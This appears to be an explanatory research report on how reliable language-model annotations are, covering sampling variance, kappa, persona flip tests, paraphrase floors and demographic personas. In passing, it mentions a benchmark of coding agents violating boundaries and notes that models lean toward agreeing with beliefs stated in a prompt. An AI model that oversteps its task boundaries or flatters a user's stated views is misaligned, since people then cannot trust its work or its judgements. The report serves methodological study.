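# How reliable are labels made by language models? Personas, surface cues and canary items

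## What does it mean for a language model's labels to be reliable?

Annotation, or labelling, means giving each text in a collection a category or score according to written instructions. For example, a political scientist might sort speeches by whether they discuss taxes, or a moderator might mark online comments as toxic or harmless. The instructions are called the codebook, and the property the labels should measure, such as toxicity or a start-up's likelihood of success, is called the construct.

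Until recently, people did most of this work. Researchers trained assistants to apply the codebook or paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both methods are slow and expensive for large collections, and two careful coders often label the same text differently.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made labelling cheaper. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, for about a third of a cent per label. Management researchers now use models to score business plans and investor pitches, and education researchers use them to code conversations between tutors and pupils. AI developers use them to grade the answers of other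 models, to supply feedback during training and to build datasets. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examined an example of each of these uses. A model that labels texts is called an LLM annotator, or usually an LLM judge when it labels the quality of an answer.

Language models have become better at labeling since 2023. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared the labels of 13 models with their own on texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. This is encouraging for the average text, but it doesn't show whether a second run would give the same label, or whether an irrelevant feature of the text or the prompt can change it.

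### The parts of a labelling prompt

A labelling prompt is everything that the model receives as input before it produces a label. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, write it as a formula:

s = concat(r, k, p, x, options(Y))

The input s joins five pieces of text end to end:

- r, the instruction, which contains the scoring rules or rubric;
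- k, the context, such as background documents or a role for the model to adopt;
- p, the question, which names the construct and the form of the answer;
- x, the text to label;
- options(Y), the list of permitted labels.

In their main test case, the text was a pair of short business descriptions. Business A was an online boutique for eco-friendly children's clothes with a subscription service, and business B sold sustainable clothing to millennials. The model had to choose which was more likely to succeed from the viewpoint of an investor in the start-up, and could answer only A or B. The investor is a persona, meaning a role, viewpoint or identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt.

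Most systems split the input into a system prompt, which sets the model's overall behaviour, and a user prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to put the task, its context and the expected output in the system prompt, and each text in the user prompt. Nakamura and colleagues built their prompts from a template with seven components, starting with the role: a role, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, definitions of the categories, classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

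The formula also shows why irrelevant material can change the label. The model computes its answer from the whole of s, and nothing in the computation isolates the text from the role or from a stray remark in the question.

### One label is one draw

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a raw score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two permitted labels, and counting only those two, the probability of A is:

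P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Here a and b are the raw scores of labels A and B, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. At a temperature of 1, the model produces A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. At 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.88. As the temperature approaches 0, the model produces the label with the higher score almost every time.

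The researcher usually sees only the letter, so an A with a probability of 0.55 looks the same in a spreadsheet as an A with a probability of 0.99. Fang and colleagues caution that the most probable label is the most likely continuation of the prompt and is not necessarily correct.

Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same investor question about the same two businesses 100 times and recorded the probability of answer A each time. It ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, so the chance of drawing B ranged from 8% to 32%. The label is therefore drawn at random from a distribution that itself varies by chance between identical queries.

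The range was just as wide at temperature 0. Camuffo and colleagues attribute this to hardware, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, and the tiny differences carry through the computation. In this example A was the more probable label on all 100 queries, so a researcher who always took the top label would not have noticed the variation. A change of the same size around a probability of 0.5 would flip the label.

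Newer models' labels also vary between runs, some more than others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature 0. It measured the consistency of each model's grades with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

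Some models do not allow temperature 0. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at temperature 0, gave identical scores across runs for 65.2% of the students. GPT-5, which had a minimum temperature of 1, did so for 13.0%, and one student's score moved by 5 points between runs. The two models also differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

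The obvious way to handle this kind of variation is to run the model repeatedly. If 16 of 20 runs return A, the probability of A is probably near 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.09, and the majority label will vary much less than a single label.

### Reliability, validity and accuracy

In everyday speech, a reliable label is one that people can trust. Measurement theory, the part of social science about turning concepts into numbers, uses the word more narrowly. Reliability means that repeating the same procedure on the same text gives the same label. Validity means that the label measures the construct, which is the concept it is meant to measure. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the ground truth, which is the label an item should get, independently of the model under test.

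Suppose a model marks a comment as toxic whenever it contains a swear word. Its labels are perfectly reliable but not valid, because they measure swearing rather than toxicity. The model misses a politely worded threat and flags a friendly compliment that contains "damn". On a forum where nearly all abuse involves swearing, its accuracy might still be 95%, and a researcher who checked it only there would see nothing wrong. The same model would be close to useless on a forum where the abuse is politely worded.

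*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) makes a related distinction between a label that is correct and a label for which the text supplies the evidence. A model might assign a speech to the right party because the speaker's name appeared in its training data, even though nothing in the speech indicates a party. Such a label counts towards accuracy, but the researcher learns nothing about the speech from it.

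Making a measure more reliable can even make it less valid. Nakamura and colleagues point out that anyone can replicate a keyword count, but that the count is typically a poor measure of the concept the researcher had in mind.

Early results showed a gap between consistency and accuracy. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT, at a temperature of 0.2, gave the same label on two runs for 97% of texts on average. In one of their tasks, it had to choose between two labels to say whether tweets from January 2023 were about content moderation, and its accuracy was 59%.

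Two kinds of error explain this gap. Random error changes from run to run and makes labels less reliable. Systematic error pushes labels in the same direction each time and makes them less valid, as Chehbouni and colleagues explain. Averaging several runs reduces random error because the highs and lows cancel out, but it doesn't reduce systematic error.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured both the random variation in a model's scores and its severity, which is a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. When a model scored the same essay repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three runs reduced this to about 25. Severity was a much bigger problem. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores,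 and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Even averaging thirty runs would not close that gap, because averaging reduces random variation but not severity.

The human scores in that study came from practice websites and are a rough standard, but the 219-point gap between the most lenient and the harshest model does not depend on them. Correlations alone would not have revealed the gap, because subtracting 189 from every score leaves a correlation unchanged. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

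### Cohen's kappa

For categories, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. It measures the agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of items on which the labels match. Pe is the share expected to match if each labeller assigned labels at random while keeping its own proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Two invented cases of 100 items illustrate this.

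| | Balanced labels | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers give yes | 40 | 0 |
| Both labellers give no | 40 | 90 |
| Only labeller 1 gives yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only labeller 2 gives yes | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.05 |

With balanced labels, each labeller marks 50 items yes. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. With the rare label, each labeller marks 5 items yes and 95 no. Chance agreement is then 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

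Raw agreement is higher for the rare label, but kappa is far lower. This also happens with real data. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents. On its file-reading measure, the judge Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators. On a measure where violations were rare, its kappa was −0.02 despite high raw agreement.

Nakamura and colleagues saw the same pattern among human coders. Their three coders agreed on 90% of labels for one task and 86% for another, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.37 for the first task and 0.64 for the second.

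The low figure matters because the two labellers in the invented case never agreed on a yes. If the study is about the yes items, 90% agreement is not reassuring. It makes sense to report raw agreement beside the corrected figure, as in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), along with the number of items that both labellers marked yes.

The words used to grade kappa values are only conventions. *AdversaBench* (2026) treats values between 0.6 and 0.8 as moderate agreement, but the same range counts as substantial on a 1977 scale that researchers still use.

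### Models that agree and are wrong

Kappa measures reliability when it compares two runs of one model, and it is a check on accuracy when it compares a model's labels with a trusted reference. A high kappa between two different models is not a sign that both are right.

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic label 100 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring. Each label gave the reason for the pupil's mistake, such as a calculation slip or a gap in understanding, or "not applicable" if the transcript did not show the reason. Two researchers labelled the excerpts independently, then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' labels. The models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the human labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the three models scored within the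 same range against the human labels, at 0.568.

The models' most common wrong label was a conceptual gap, whatever category the humans had chosen. The researchers withheld a diagnosis for 21 of the excerpts, while each model did so for only 9 or 10. In one of those 21, the pupil correctly stated two steps of a division before the response broke off, and all three models labelled it a conceptual gap. If the study had compared the models only with each other, their labels would have looked reliable.

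Human labels can be unreliable too. Before the two researchers settled their disagreements, they agreed at a kappa of only 0.588, about as well as the best model agreed with their final labels. The sample was also small, with only six examples of some categories.

Nakamura and colleagues go further in questioning human labels. On the seven tasks where their human coders agreed most, agreement among the coders averaged 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the human labels. On the other seven tasks, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts the human coders disagreed on. For one task, a clearer codebook raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts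 and vague rules, and that the human label should not automatically be treated as correct. They acknowledge that the human benchmark was probably easier to match because their coders had no training or practice round.

This is a good argument against counting every mismatch as the model's mistake, but it is weaker when the mismatches lean towards one label. An agreement rate counts mismatches without recording their direction, so a model could match people as often as people match each other and still have such a lean. Cohn and colleagues found the lean by checking which categories the models confused.

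### Where the variation comes from

Camuffo and colleagues trace unstable labels to five sources: the construct and its rubric, the interface, the model's preferences, the extraction of the label, and the system as a whole. If the construct is vague, the labels may instead reflect something easier to detect, such as how well a text reads. The interface includes the prompt's wording, order and layout, and any names or marks of prestige in it. The model's preferences include a tendency to agree with beliefs stated in the prompt and to favour text in its own style. Extraction, which turns the model's output into a recorded label, can fail even when the output is right. The system includes model versions, hardware, and the rule for combining several runs or models.

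This report covers personas, surface cues and stated beliefs, which fall under the interface and the model's preferences. A surface cue is a feature such as length, polish or a famous name that is not part of the construct. All three can produce systematic error. If a model scores long answers too highly, it may do so on every run, so repeating the query will not reveal the error. To detect it, the researcher has to change the persona, cue or stated belief and see whether the label changes, or use canary items, which are test cases with a known answer in which a surface cue points to the wrong label.

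## How far does a role written into the prompt move the labels?

Researchers give a language model a role for different reasons. Some open every prompt with a generic role, such as an experienced research assistant, hoping for more careful labels. Others assign the role of someone with a stake in the matter, such as an investor, to learn how investors would judge a business plan. Some assign demographic personas to imitate the answers of a group of people, which raises the separate question of whether the imitation is accurate.

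A role written into the prompt can have a very small or very large effect on the labels. In one experiment on political texts, a generic role changed the models' agreement with human coders by about one percentage point. In a different experiment, telling the model to answer as an environmental activist reversed its judgement of two clothing businesses. Much of the difference comes from the choice of role and text, and some from what the researchers measured.

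### A role as a shift in log-odds

The odds of label A are its probability divided by the probability of label B. If A has a probability of 0.8, its odds are 4, because it is four times as likely as B. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With two labels, they follow directly from the model's raw scores:

log-odds of A = ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (a − b) / T

As before, a and b are the raw scores of the two labels. Adding a role to the prompt changes these scores. If the role lowers a − b by 1 at a temperature of 1, the log-odds of the first label fall by 1 whatever their starting value, but how far its probability falls depends on that value.

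| Probability of A without the role | Log-odds without the role | Log-odds with the role | Probability of A with the role | More probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.31 | Changes to B |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.46 | Changes to B |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.60 | Stays A |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.94 | 0.87 | Stays A |

A log-odds shift of −1 changes which label is more probable only for items that started with a probability between 0.50 and 0.73. A shift of −3 would also change it for items that started as high as 0.95. Modest role effects therefore change labels mainly on borderline items, so the same role can change many labels in one corpus and few in another, depending on how many borderline items each contains.

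For the item at 0.95, the chance of receiving a B on a single draw rises from 5% to about 13%. This adds some noise to the labels, even though A remains the more likely label.

This is a simplification, because a real role would shift some labels more than others. An activist role, for example, probably affects the label for a text about recycled cotton more than the label for one about accounting software.

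### The persona flip test

Camuffo and colleagues include the persona flip test among their checks for biased labels. The researcher labels the same items with and without a persona, keeps everything else equal, and counts the labels that change. The prompt without a persona is the neutral default, but its labels may not be neutral because the model still has tendencies from its training. The test therefore measures how much the labels differ between the two prompts, not how accurate either set is.

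A thorough version has seven steps and uses the numbers of wordings and draws that Camuffo and colleagues recommend for tasks with a single label per item.

1. Draw a sample of items from the corpus, for example 100, and make sure that it includes some borderline ones.
2. Write a neutral prompt and a role prompt that differ only in the role.
3. Write at least three wordings of each prompt without changing its meaning.
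4. Label every item about 20 times with every wording and keep the majority label. If the provider returns probabilities, keep those too.
5. Compare the neutral wordings with the role wordings. The flip rate is the share of items whose label differs, averaged over these pairs.
6. Compare the wordings of the neutral prompt with one another, and do the same for the role prompt. The average share of labels that differ is the paraphrase floor, the amount of change that rewording alone produces.
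7. Compare the flip rate with the paraphrase floor, and count the flips in each direction.

The repeated draws in step 4 matter because single labels can flip by chance. If a model labels an item A with probability 0.8, two draws from the same prompt will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A researcher who drew one label per prompt could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the role. Majority labels vary much less, and the paraphrase floor includes most of the remaining chance variation because each wording is sampled separately.

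There is little sign that a role matters if it changes 12% of labels and rewording the prompt changes 11%, but it clearly matters if the figures are 30% and 5%. A sample with many borderline items will have a higher flip rate than the whole corpus, so it makes sense to calculate separate rates for clear and borderline items.

With 100 items, two prompts, three wordings of each prompt and 20 draws, the test needs 12,000 labels. They would cost about $40 at the price Gilardi and colleagues paid in 2023, a third of a cent per label.

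### Flip rate and net shift

The flip rate counts every changed label, whatever the direction. The net shift is the change in the share of items that receive a given label, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. Two roles with the same flip rate can have very different net shifts, as in these invented results for 100 items.

| | Role 1 | Role 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that change from yes to no | 10 | 18 |
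| Labels that change from no to yes | 10 | 2 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Net shift in the share of yes labels | 0 points | −16 points |
| McNemar statistic | 0 | 12.8 |

McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. For role 2 it is (18 − 2)² / (18 + 2) = 12.8. If both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. Role 2's value is well above that, so the role almost certainly pushes labels towards no.

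Role 1 changed a fifth of the labels, but a study that reported only the share of yes labels would not show this. The changes matter if the researcher wants to know which texts are positive or what distinguishes them from the rest. McNemar's test would not detect the changes either, because it only tests whether labels switch from yes to no more often than from no to yes, or the reverse.

### Investor, founder and environmental activist

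In August 2025, Camuffo and colleagues gave the model their pair of business descriptions and asked which business was more likely to succeed from the viewpoint of an investor in the start-up, its founder or an environmental activist. They queried the model 20 times for each role and compared the average probability of each answer.

| Roles compared | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Investor and founder | 15.76 |
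| Investor and environmental activist | 69.36 |
| Founder and environmental activist | 85.12 |

The largest difference is the sum of the other two, so the investor's probability falls between the founder's and the activist's. In the 100 repeated queries described earlier, the probability of business A under the investor question was between 0.68 and 0.92. If the same model answered here, the founder's probability of A must have been at least 0.85 and the activist's at most 0.15, so the activist role reversed the label.

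If the investor's average was 0.77, roughly the middle of the possible range, the activist role lowered the log-odds by about 3.7. A shift that large would reverse even a label with a probability of 0.97, so it would affect more than just borderline items.

Every query concerned the same two businesses, and twenty answers about one pair of texts don't show whether the activist role would have the same effect on other texts. The p-values are below 0.001, but this means only that the difference would probably reappear if someone asked about the same pair again.

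The effect of a role also depends on the pair being compared. Both businesses sold eco-friendly clothing, but business B aimed at environmentally conscious customers and planned to plant trees with environmental organisations. An activist has an obvious reason to prefer B, even though the question was which business would succeed. The same role might have little effect on a comparison of two payroll companies.

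The experiment also had no neutral condition, so it shows how much the labels differ between roles, but not which role's labels are closest to those the model would give without a role.

A second experiment on the same pair shows how much paraphrasing alone moves the result for the investor question. Camuffo and colleagues compared the original wording with four rewordings. Replacing "likely" with "probable" moved the result by 3.23 points, which was within the noise. Asking which business had "the greater likelihood of success" moved it by 16.50 points. A third rewording kept every word but moved the phrase about the investor's viewpoint from the start of the question to the end. Its result differed from those of the other wordings by 8.38 to 28.10 points.

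The 15.76-point gap between investor and founder is therefore within the range that rewording alone can produce, so it is weak evidence that the model treats the two roles differently. The activist's 69.36 points are well outside that range.

For comparison, asking which business description was better written, instead of which business was more likely to succeed, moved the result by about 13 points. On this pair, some rewordings of one question moved the result more than asking a different question did.

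The starting point also varies by model. Camuffo and colleagues put the investor question to six models 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose business A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time. A role that favours B could hardly lower Claude's figure, so the same role might seem to have a large effect on one model and little effect on another.

### A generic role on 1,400 texts

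Nakamura and colleagues tested a role on far more material, using the 100 texts from each of their 14 political science studies. They switched six parts of their prompt template on and off, including the role, and ran all 64 combinations for each study on seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The largest had 27 billion parameters.

They then estimated how much each part changed the models' agreement with the three human coders, averaged over all combinations of the other parts. The role raised agreement by about 1.3 percentage points. Explicit classification rules raised it by 3.1 points and standardised label wording by 1.6. The step-by-step instruction and the topic definition each added about 0.6 points, and the description of the study about 0.3.

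The measured effect of a role was 1.3 points in one experiment and 69 in another, partly because the two figures measure different things. The 1.3 points is a gain in agreement with human coders, which can be small even when many labels change, because new mistakes offset corrections. For example, suppose a model matches the human label on 80 of 100 texts, and a role corrects 10 mistakes but introduces 9 new ones. The role has changed 19 labels, but agreement has risen by only 1 point.

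The roles also differed. Nakamura and colleagues wrote definitions and rules for each study, but used a general role that was not specific to any study. Such a role gives the model no obvious reason to prefer one label, whereas the role of an environmental activist does, at least when the text is about the environment.

The third difference is that most of the 1,400 texts were probably not close calls, so a small shift in log-odds would leave their labels unchanged. For each text, Nakamura and colleagues calculated the chance that two of the 64 prompts, picked at random, would give different labels. In the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, this chance averaged 4.1% for GPT-OSS-20B when the three coders agreed and 16.5% when they did not. Six of the seven models showed the same pattern. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest, whose labels varied about as much when the coders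 agreed as when they did not.

This result fits the log-odds account if the texts people disagree on are also the ones the models are least certain about. But it covers all six parts of the prompt together, not the role alone.

The two experiments are compatible because a generic role makes little difference to average agreement on ordinary texts, while a role with a stake in a text's subject can overturn its label. Neither experiment measured how many labels an investor or activist role would change across several hundred varied texts, which a researcher planning to use such a role would need to know.

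It is also unclear how well these results apply to the strongest models of late 2026. A better model might change fewer labels because it assigns them with higher confidence, or change more because it follows the role more closely. Tests of other parts of the prompt show that the labels of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, still depend on the wording.

### How high is the paraphrase floor?

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, measured how rewording a prompt affects the labels when nothing else changes. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational, and ran them at temperature 0. The task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number.

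The accuracy of GPT-4o mini ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on how the prompt was worded. The best prompt told the model to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer. The worst asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Most researchers would consider these two wordings interchangeable. The accuracy of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

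With GPT-4o mini, two wordings gave the same label for about 71% of questions on average, so the paraphrase floor (the share of labels that change with rewording alone) was about 29%. On a task like this, if a role changed a quarter of the labels, its effect would be indistinguishable from that of rewording.

Liu's remedy is to label each item with several wordings and take the majority. With five wordings per vote, agreement between votes rose to nearly 90%, and with ten it reached 95%. As with repeated runs, voting doesn't remove an error that all the votes share. Voting over many wordings of an activist prompt would give a steadier estimate of the activist's label but not bring it closer to the neutral label.

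On a second task, rating the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-point scale, Liu found much less variation and concluded that the models' factual knowledge makes their labels more stable. The lower variation is partly due to the scoring, which gave partial credit when two wordings produced neighbouring grades. When Liu counted only identical grades, pairs of wordings agreed on between 46% and 71% of claims. At least 29% of the grades therefore changed with the wording, so they are hardly stable enough for a study that treats them as categories.

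*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply the definition they receive. Researchers disagree about what counts as a protest or an act of terrorism, so the team collected competing definitions of six concepts from published datasets and studies. They had models label the same texts under each definition. Definition sensitivity is the average share of labels that differed between definitions. To measure how much labels change with wording alone, the team also paraphrased some of the definitions without changing the rules, and they called this baseline the paraphrase floor.

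The calculation is the same as in the persona flip test, but with a definition in place of the role. These results are for Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three models tested.

| Concept | Labels changed by a different definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Assassination | 48.6% | 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 21.0% | 11.8% |
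| Hate speech | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Fake news | 61.0% | 22.2% |

A new definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as a paraphrase did, across every concept and all three models. The individual changes also make sense. For example, one text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three models counted it as a protest when the definition required at least three participants but rejected it when the definition required at least 50, citing that minimum as the reason.

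The numbers for hate speech are low partly because few labels could change. No definition led any model to label more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech. The numbers for fake news are high because Claude Sonnet 5 received up to 50 texts at a time and often gave the whole batch the same label. Under one definition, all 50 labels in a batch changed when Mamaev and colleagues reran it.

They also measured a repeat floor, which is the share of labels that change when the same prompt runs twice. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was 5.0% on protest and 12.2% on assassination, based on only 182 labels in total. On assassination, a paraphrase changed no more labels than a rerun did, so the 12.1% in the table may be entirely random variation. This is a good reason to include a rerun in any flip test.

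The protest results also include a real example of a high flip rate with a small net shift. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, published a stricter definition of protest in 2024 that no longer covers labour strikes. When Mamaev and colleagues replaced the 2021 definition with the new one, 20.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's labels changed, but the share of texts it labelled as protests fell by only 1.7 percentage points, from 72.0% to 70.3%.

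Claude's label changes partly cancelled out. Of the 3,249 texts, 309 went from protest to not a protest and 14 went the other way, which alone would have lowered the share of protests by about 9 points. Other texts moved from "indeterminate" to protest and offset most of that drop. In Gemma 4 31B, only 9.7% of labels changed, but the share of protests fell by 7.3 points. The new definition changed twice as many of Claude's labels as of Gemma's, although a comparison of totals would have suggested that it mattered far more for Gemma.

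A definition is supposed to decide the label, so a flip rate well above the floor is a sign that the model is using it. But most codebooks don't mention a role, so if adding one changes the labels by more than the floor, the labels depend on something the researcher never meant to measure. The exception is a study of how investors or activists judge texts, where the role is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

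### Labels that stay put when they should move

A low flip rate may mean that the model applies the codebook whatever role it is given. It may also mean that the prompt has little effect, and the model labels by its default definition of the concept instead of the codebook's.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found evidence of the second problem. It matters for labels such as toxicity, whose meaning depends on the policy being applied. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, gives the example of telling another player "you are awful at this", which may count as toxic in an online game but not under a hate speech policy, because it doesn't target a protected group. A model that learned one idea of toxicity in training can't label that message correctly in both cases unless the prompt changes its label.

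Nine models labelled comments from five datasets, first with a prompt that only named the category. Later prompts added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both, and others came from software that searches for better prompts. The added material corrected only 34.8% of the errors made with the first prompt. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B, and larger models were not consistently easier to correct.

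Better prompts were much less likely to correct a wrong label when the model was confident in it. Each model gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its label. Better prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors scored between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those scored above 90. The log-odds account predicts roughly this, since the same shift reverses a low-confidence label but not a high-confidence one. The pattern did not hold at very low confidence, where most of the errors were on short fragments such as "noob" that were hard to judge without the rest of the conversation.

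Casanova and colleagues also tried a three-turn conversation, adding examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider. By the third turn, the models had corrected only 18.7% of their errors and 8.5% of their confident errors.

But the models did use the definitions they were given. Casanova and colleagues tested definitions from the wrong dataset. A narrow one about hate speech on Twitter changed 23.1% of the labels and made the models flag too few comments, while a broad one about toxicity in games made them flag too many. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the prompt contained, so it did not reveal that a definition was wrong.

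A new instruction can therefore move the boundary between labels and change the labels of items near it, whether or not the instruction is right, while leaving confident mistakes further away uncorrected.

The figure of 34.8% is open to a reasonable objection, because it counts any mismatch with the dataset's label as an error, and that label may itself be wrong or debatable. The study also used older models, including GPT-4o mini and the Llama 3 family. The newer models that Mamaev and colleagues tested clearly responded to definitions, but their study measured whether labels changed, not whether they became more accurate.

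A persona flip test should also include a change that ought to move the labels. A researcher can replace the codebook's definition with a competing one and run the same items again. If the new definition changes 40% of labels and the role changes 5%, close to the floor, the model is following the codebook and ignoring the role. If neither changes more labels than the floor, the labels probably reflect the model's own notion of the concept, as Mamaev and colleagues suggest for definitions, and the low flip rate for the role doesn't show that the model is following the codebook.

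Casanova and colleagues also offer a check that needs no labelled data. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

### Do human coders react to wording too?

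Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question can change people's answers, so it may seem unfair to hold models to a stricter standard than the human coders they replace.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same reworded prompts. Five open-weight models and crowd workers from the United States rated how offensive comments were and identified emotions in short texts. For each task, the study compared a basic prompt with nine variations, ranging from trivial changes, such as a typing error or a different conjunction, to more substantial ones, such as a new set of labels or added definitions. Ten people answered each version of each question, and each person saw only one version of a task.

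Li and colleagues compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and increases the more the distributions differ. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, which seems to suggest that people are more sensitive to wording.

However, the averages are misleading. In the offensiveness task, changing a conjunction produced a divergence of 0.31 among people, and changing the set of labels produced 0.35. A conjunction is very unlikely to affect people almost as much as a new rating scale. Li and colleagues also think the divergence is probably high because ten answers per question are too few, so two groups of ten would differ noticeably even with identical instructions. The models gave 100 answers per question and had much less of this noise.

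The divergence barely depended on the rewording for people (standard deviation 0.03), but it varied more for models (0.14). In the offensiveness task, the conjunction produced divergences of 0.03 to 0.10 in the five models, while the new set of labels produced divergences of 0.35 to 0.57.

A new set of labels significantly changed people's answers in both tasks, as it did the models'. Reversing the order of the labels also significantly affected people's offensiveness ratings, and being told to be careful affected their emotion labels more than it affected the models'. Overall, though, typing errors and label order affected people less than they affected the models.

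The objection is therefore partly right, because some of the instability in models' labels also exists in human coding, and a fair comparison would subtract it. But Li and colleagues used older, fairly small models and did not test roles. People asked to judge a business as an environmental activist would probably change their answers too, but these experiments don't show whether the change would be more or less than 69 points.

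Testing prompts on people costs more than testing them on a model. Li and colleagues spent £2,400 to try ten prompts on people in each of two tasks, using about a tenth of the texts in the original datasets.

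## Do demographic personas bring labels closer to those of the people named?

Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who reads it. Researchers call tasks like judging offensiveness subjective, because people can disagree about the same comment without anyone making a mistake. Taking the majority label hides this disagreement, and if most coders come from one group, the label mostly reflects that group's view.

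In demographic prompting, a researcher adds a profile to the prompt, such as "you are a Black woman aged 35 to 39", and hopes that the model will rate the text as people with that profile would. If this works, a study could cheaply include groups that are small, expensive to recruit or hard to reach. Demographic personas are also easier to check than investor or activist roles, because several datasets record each rater's age, gender, race and education.

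In most tests, demographic personas have not brought models' labels much closer to those of the people named. Giving a model a profile often does little to improve its average agreement with human raters, and in one comparison of 23 models, it moved the typical chat model's ratings of offensiveness further from those of Black annotators. Models are better at estimating the average view of a large group.

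### How much is there to reproduce?

A profile can help only as far as people's characteristics predict their labels. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this for ten sets of ratings and, for comparison, a survey question about voting. They used a regression to predict each rating from the rater's persona variables, accounting for some texts being rated higher than others. The variables were mostly demographic, but some datasets also recorded attitudes and habits.

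| What people judged | Variance explained by persona variables |
|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3.6% |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% |
| Their own vote for US president in 2012 | 71.9% |

Variables that explain a share R² of the variance reduce the typical prediction error by 1 − √(1 − R²), which is about 1.5% for offensiveness and 47% for the presidential vote. Even a model that used the profile as well as the regression does would therefore predict an individual's offensiveness ratings only slightly better than one without the profile.

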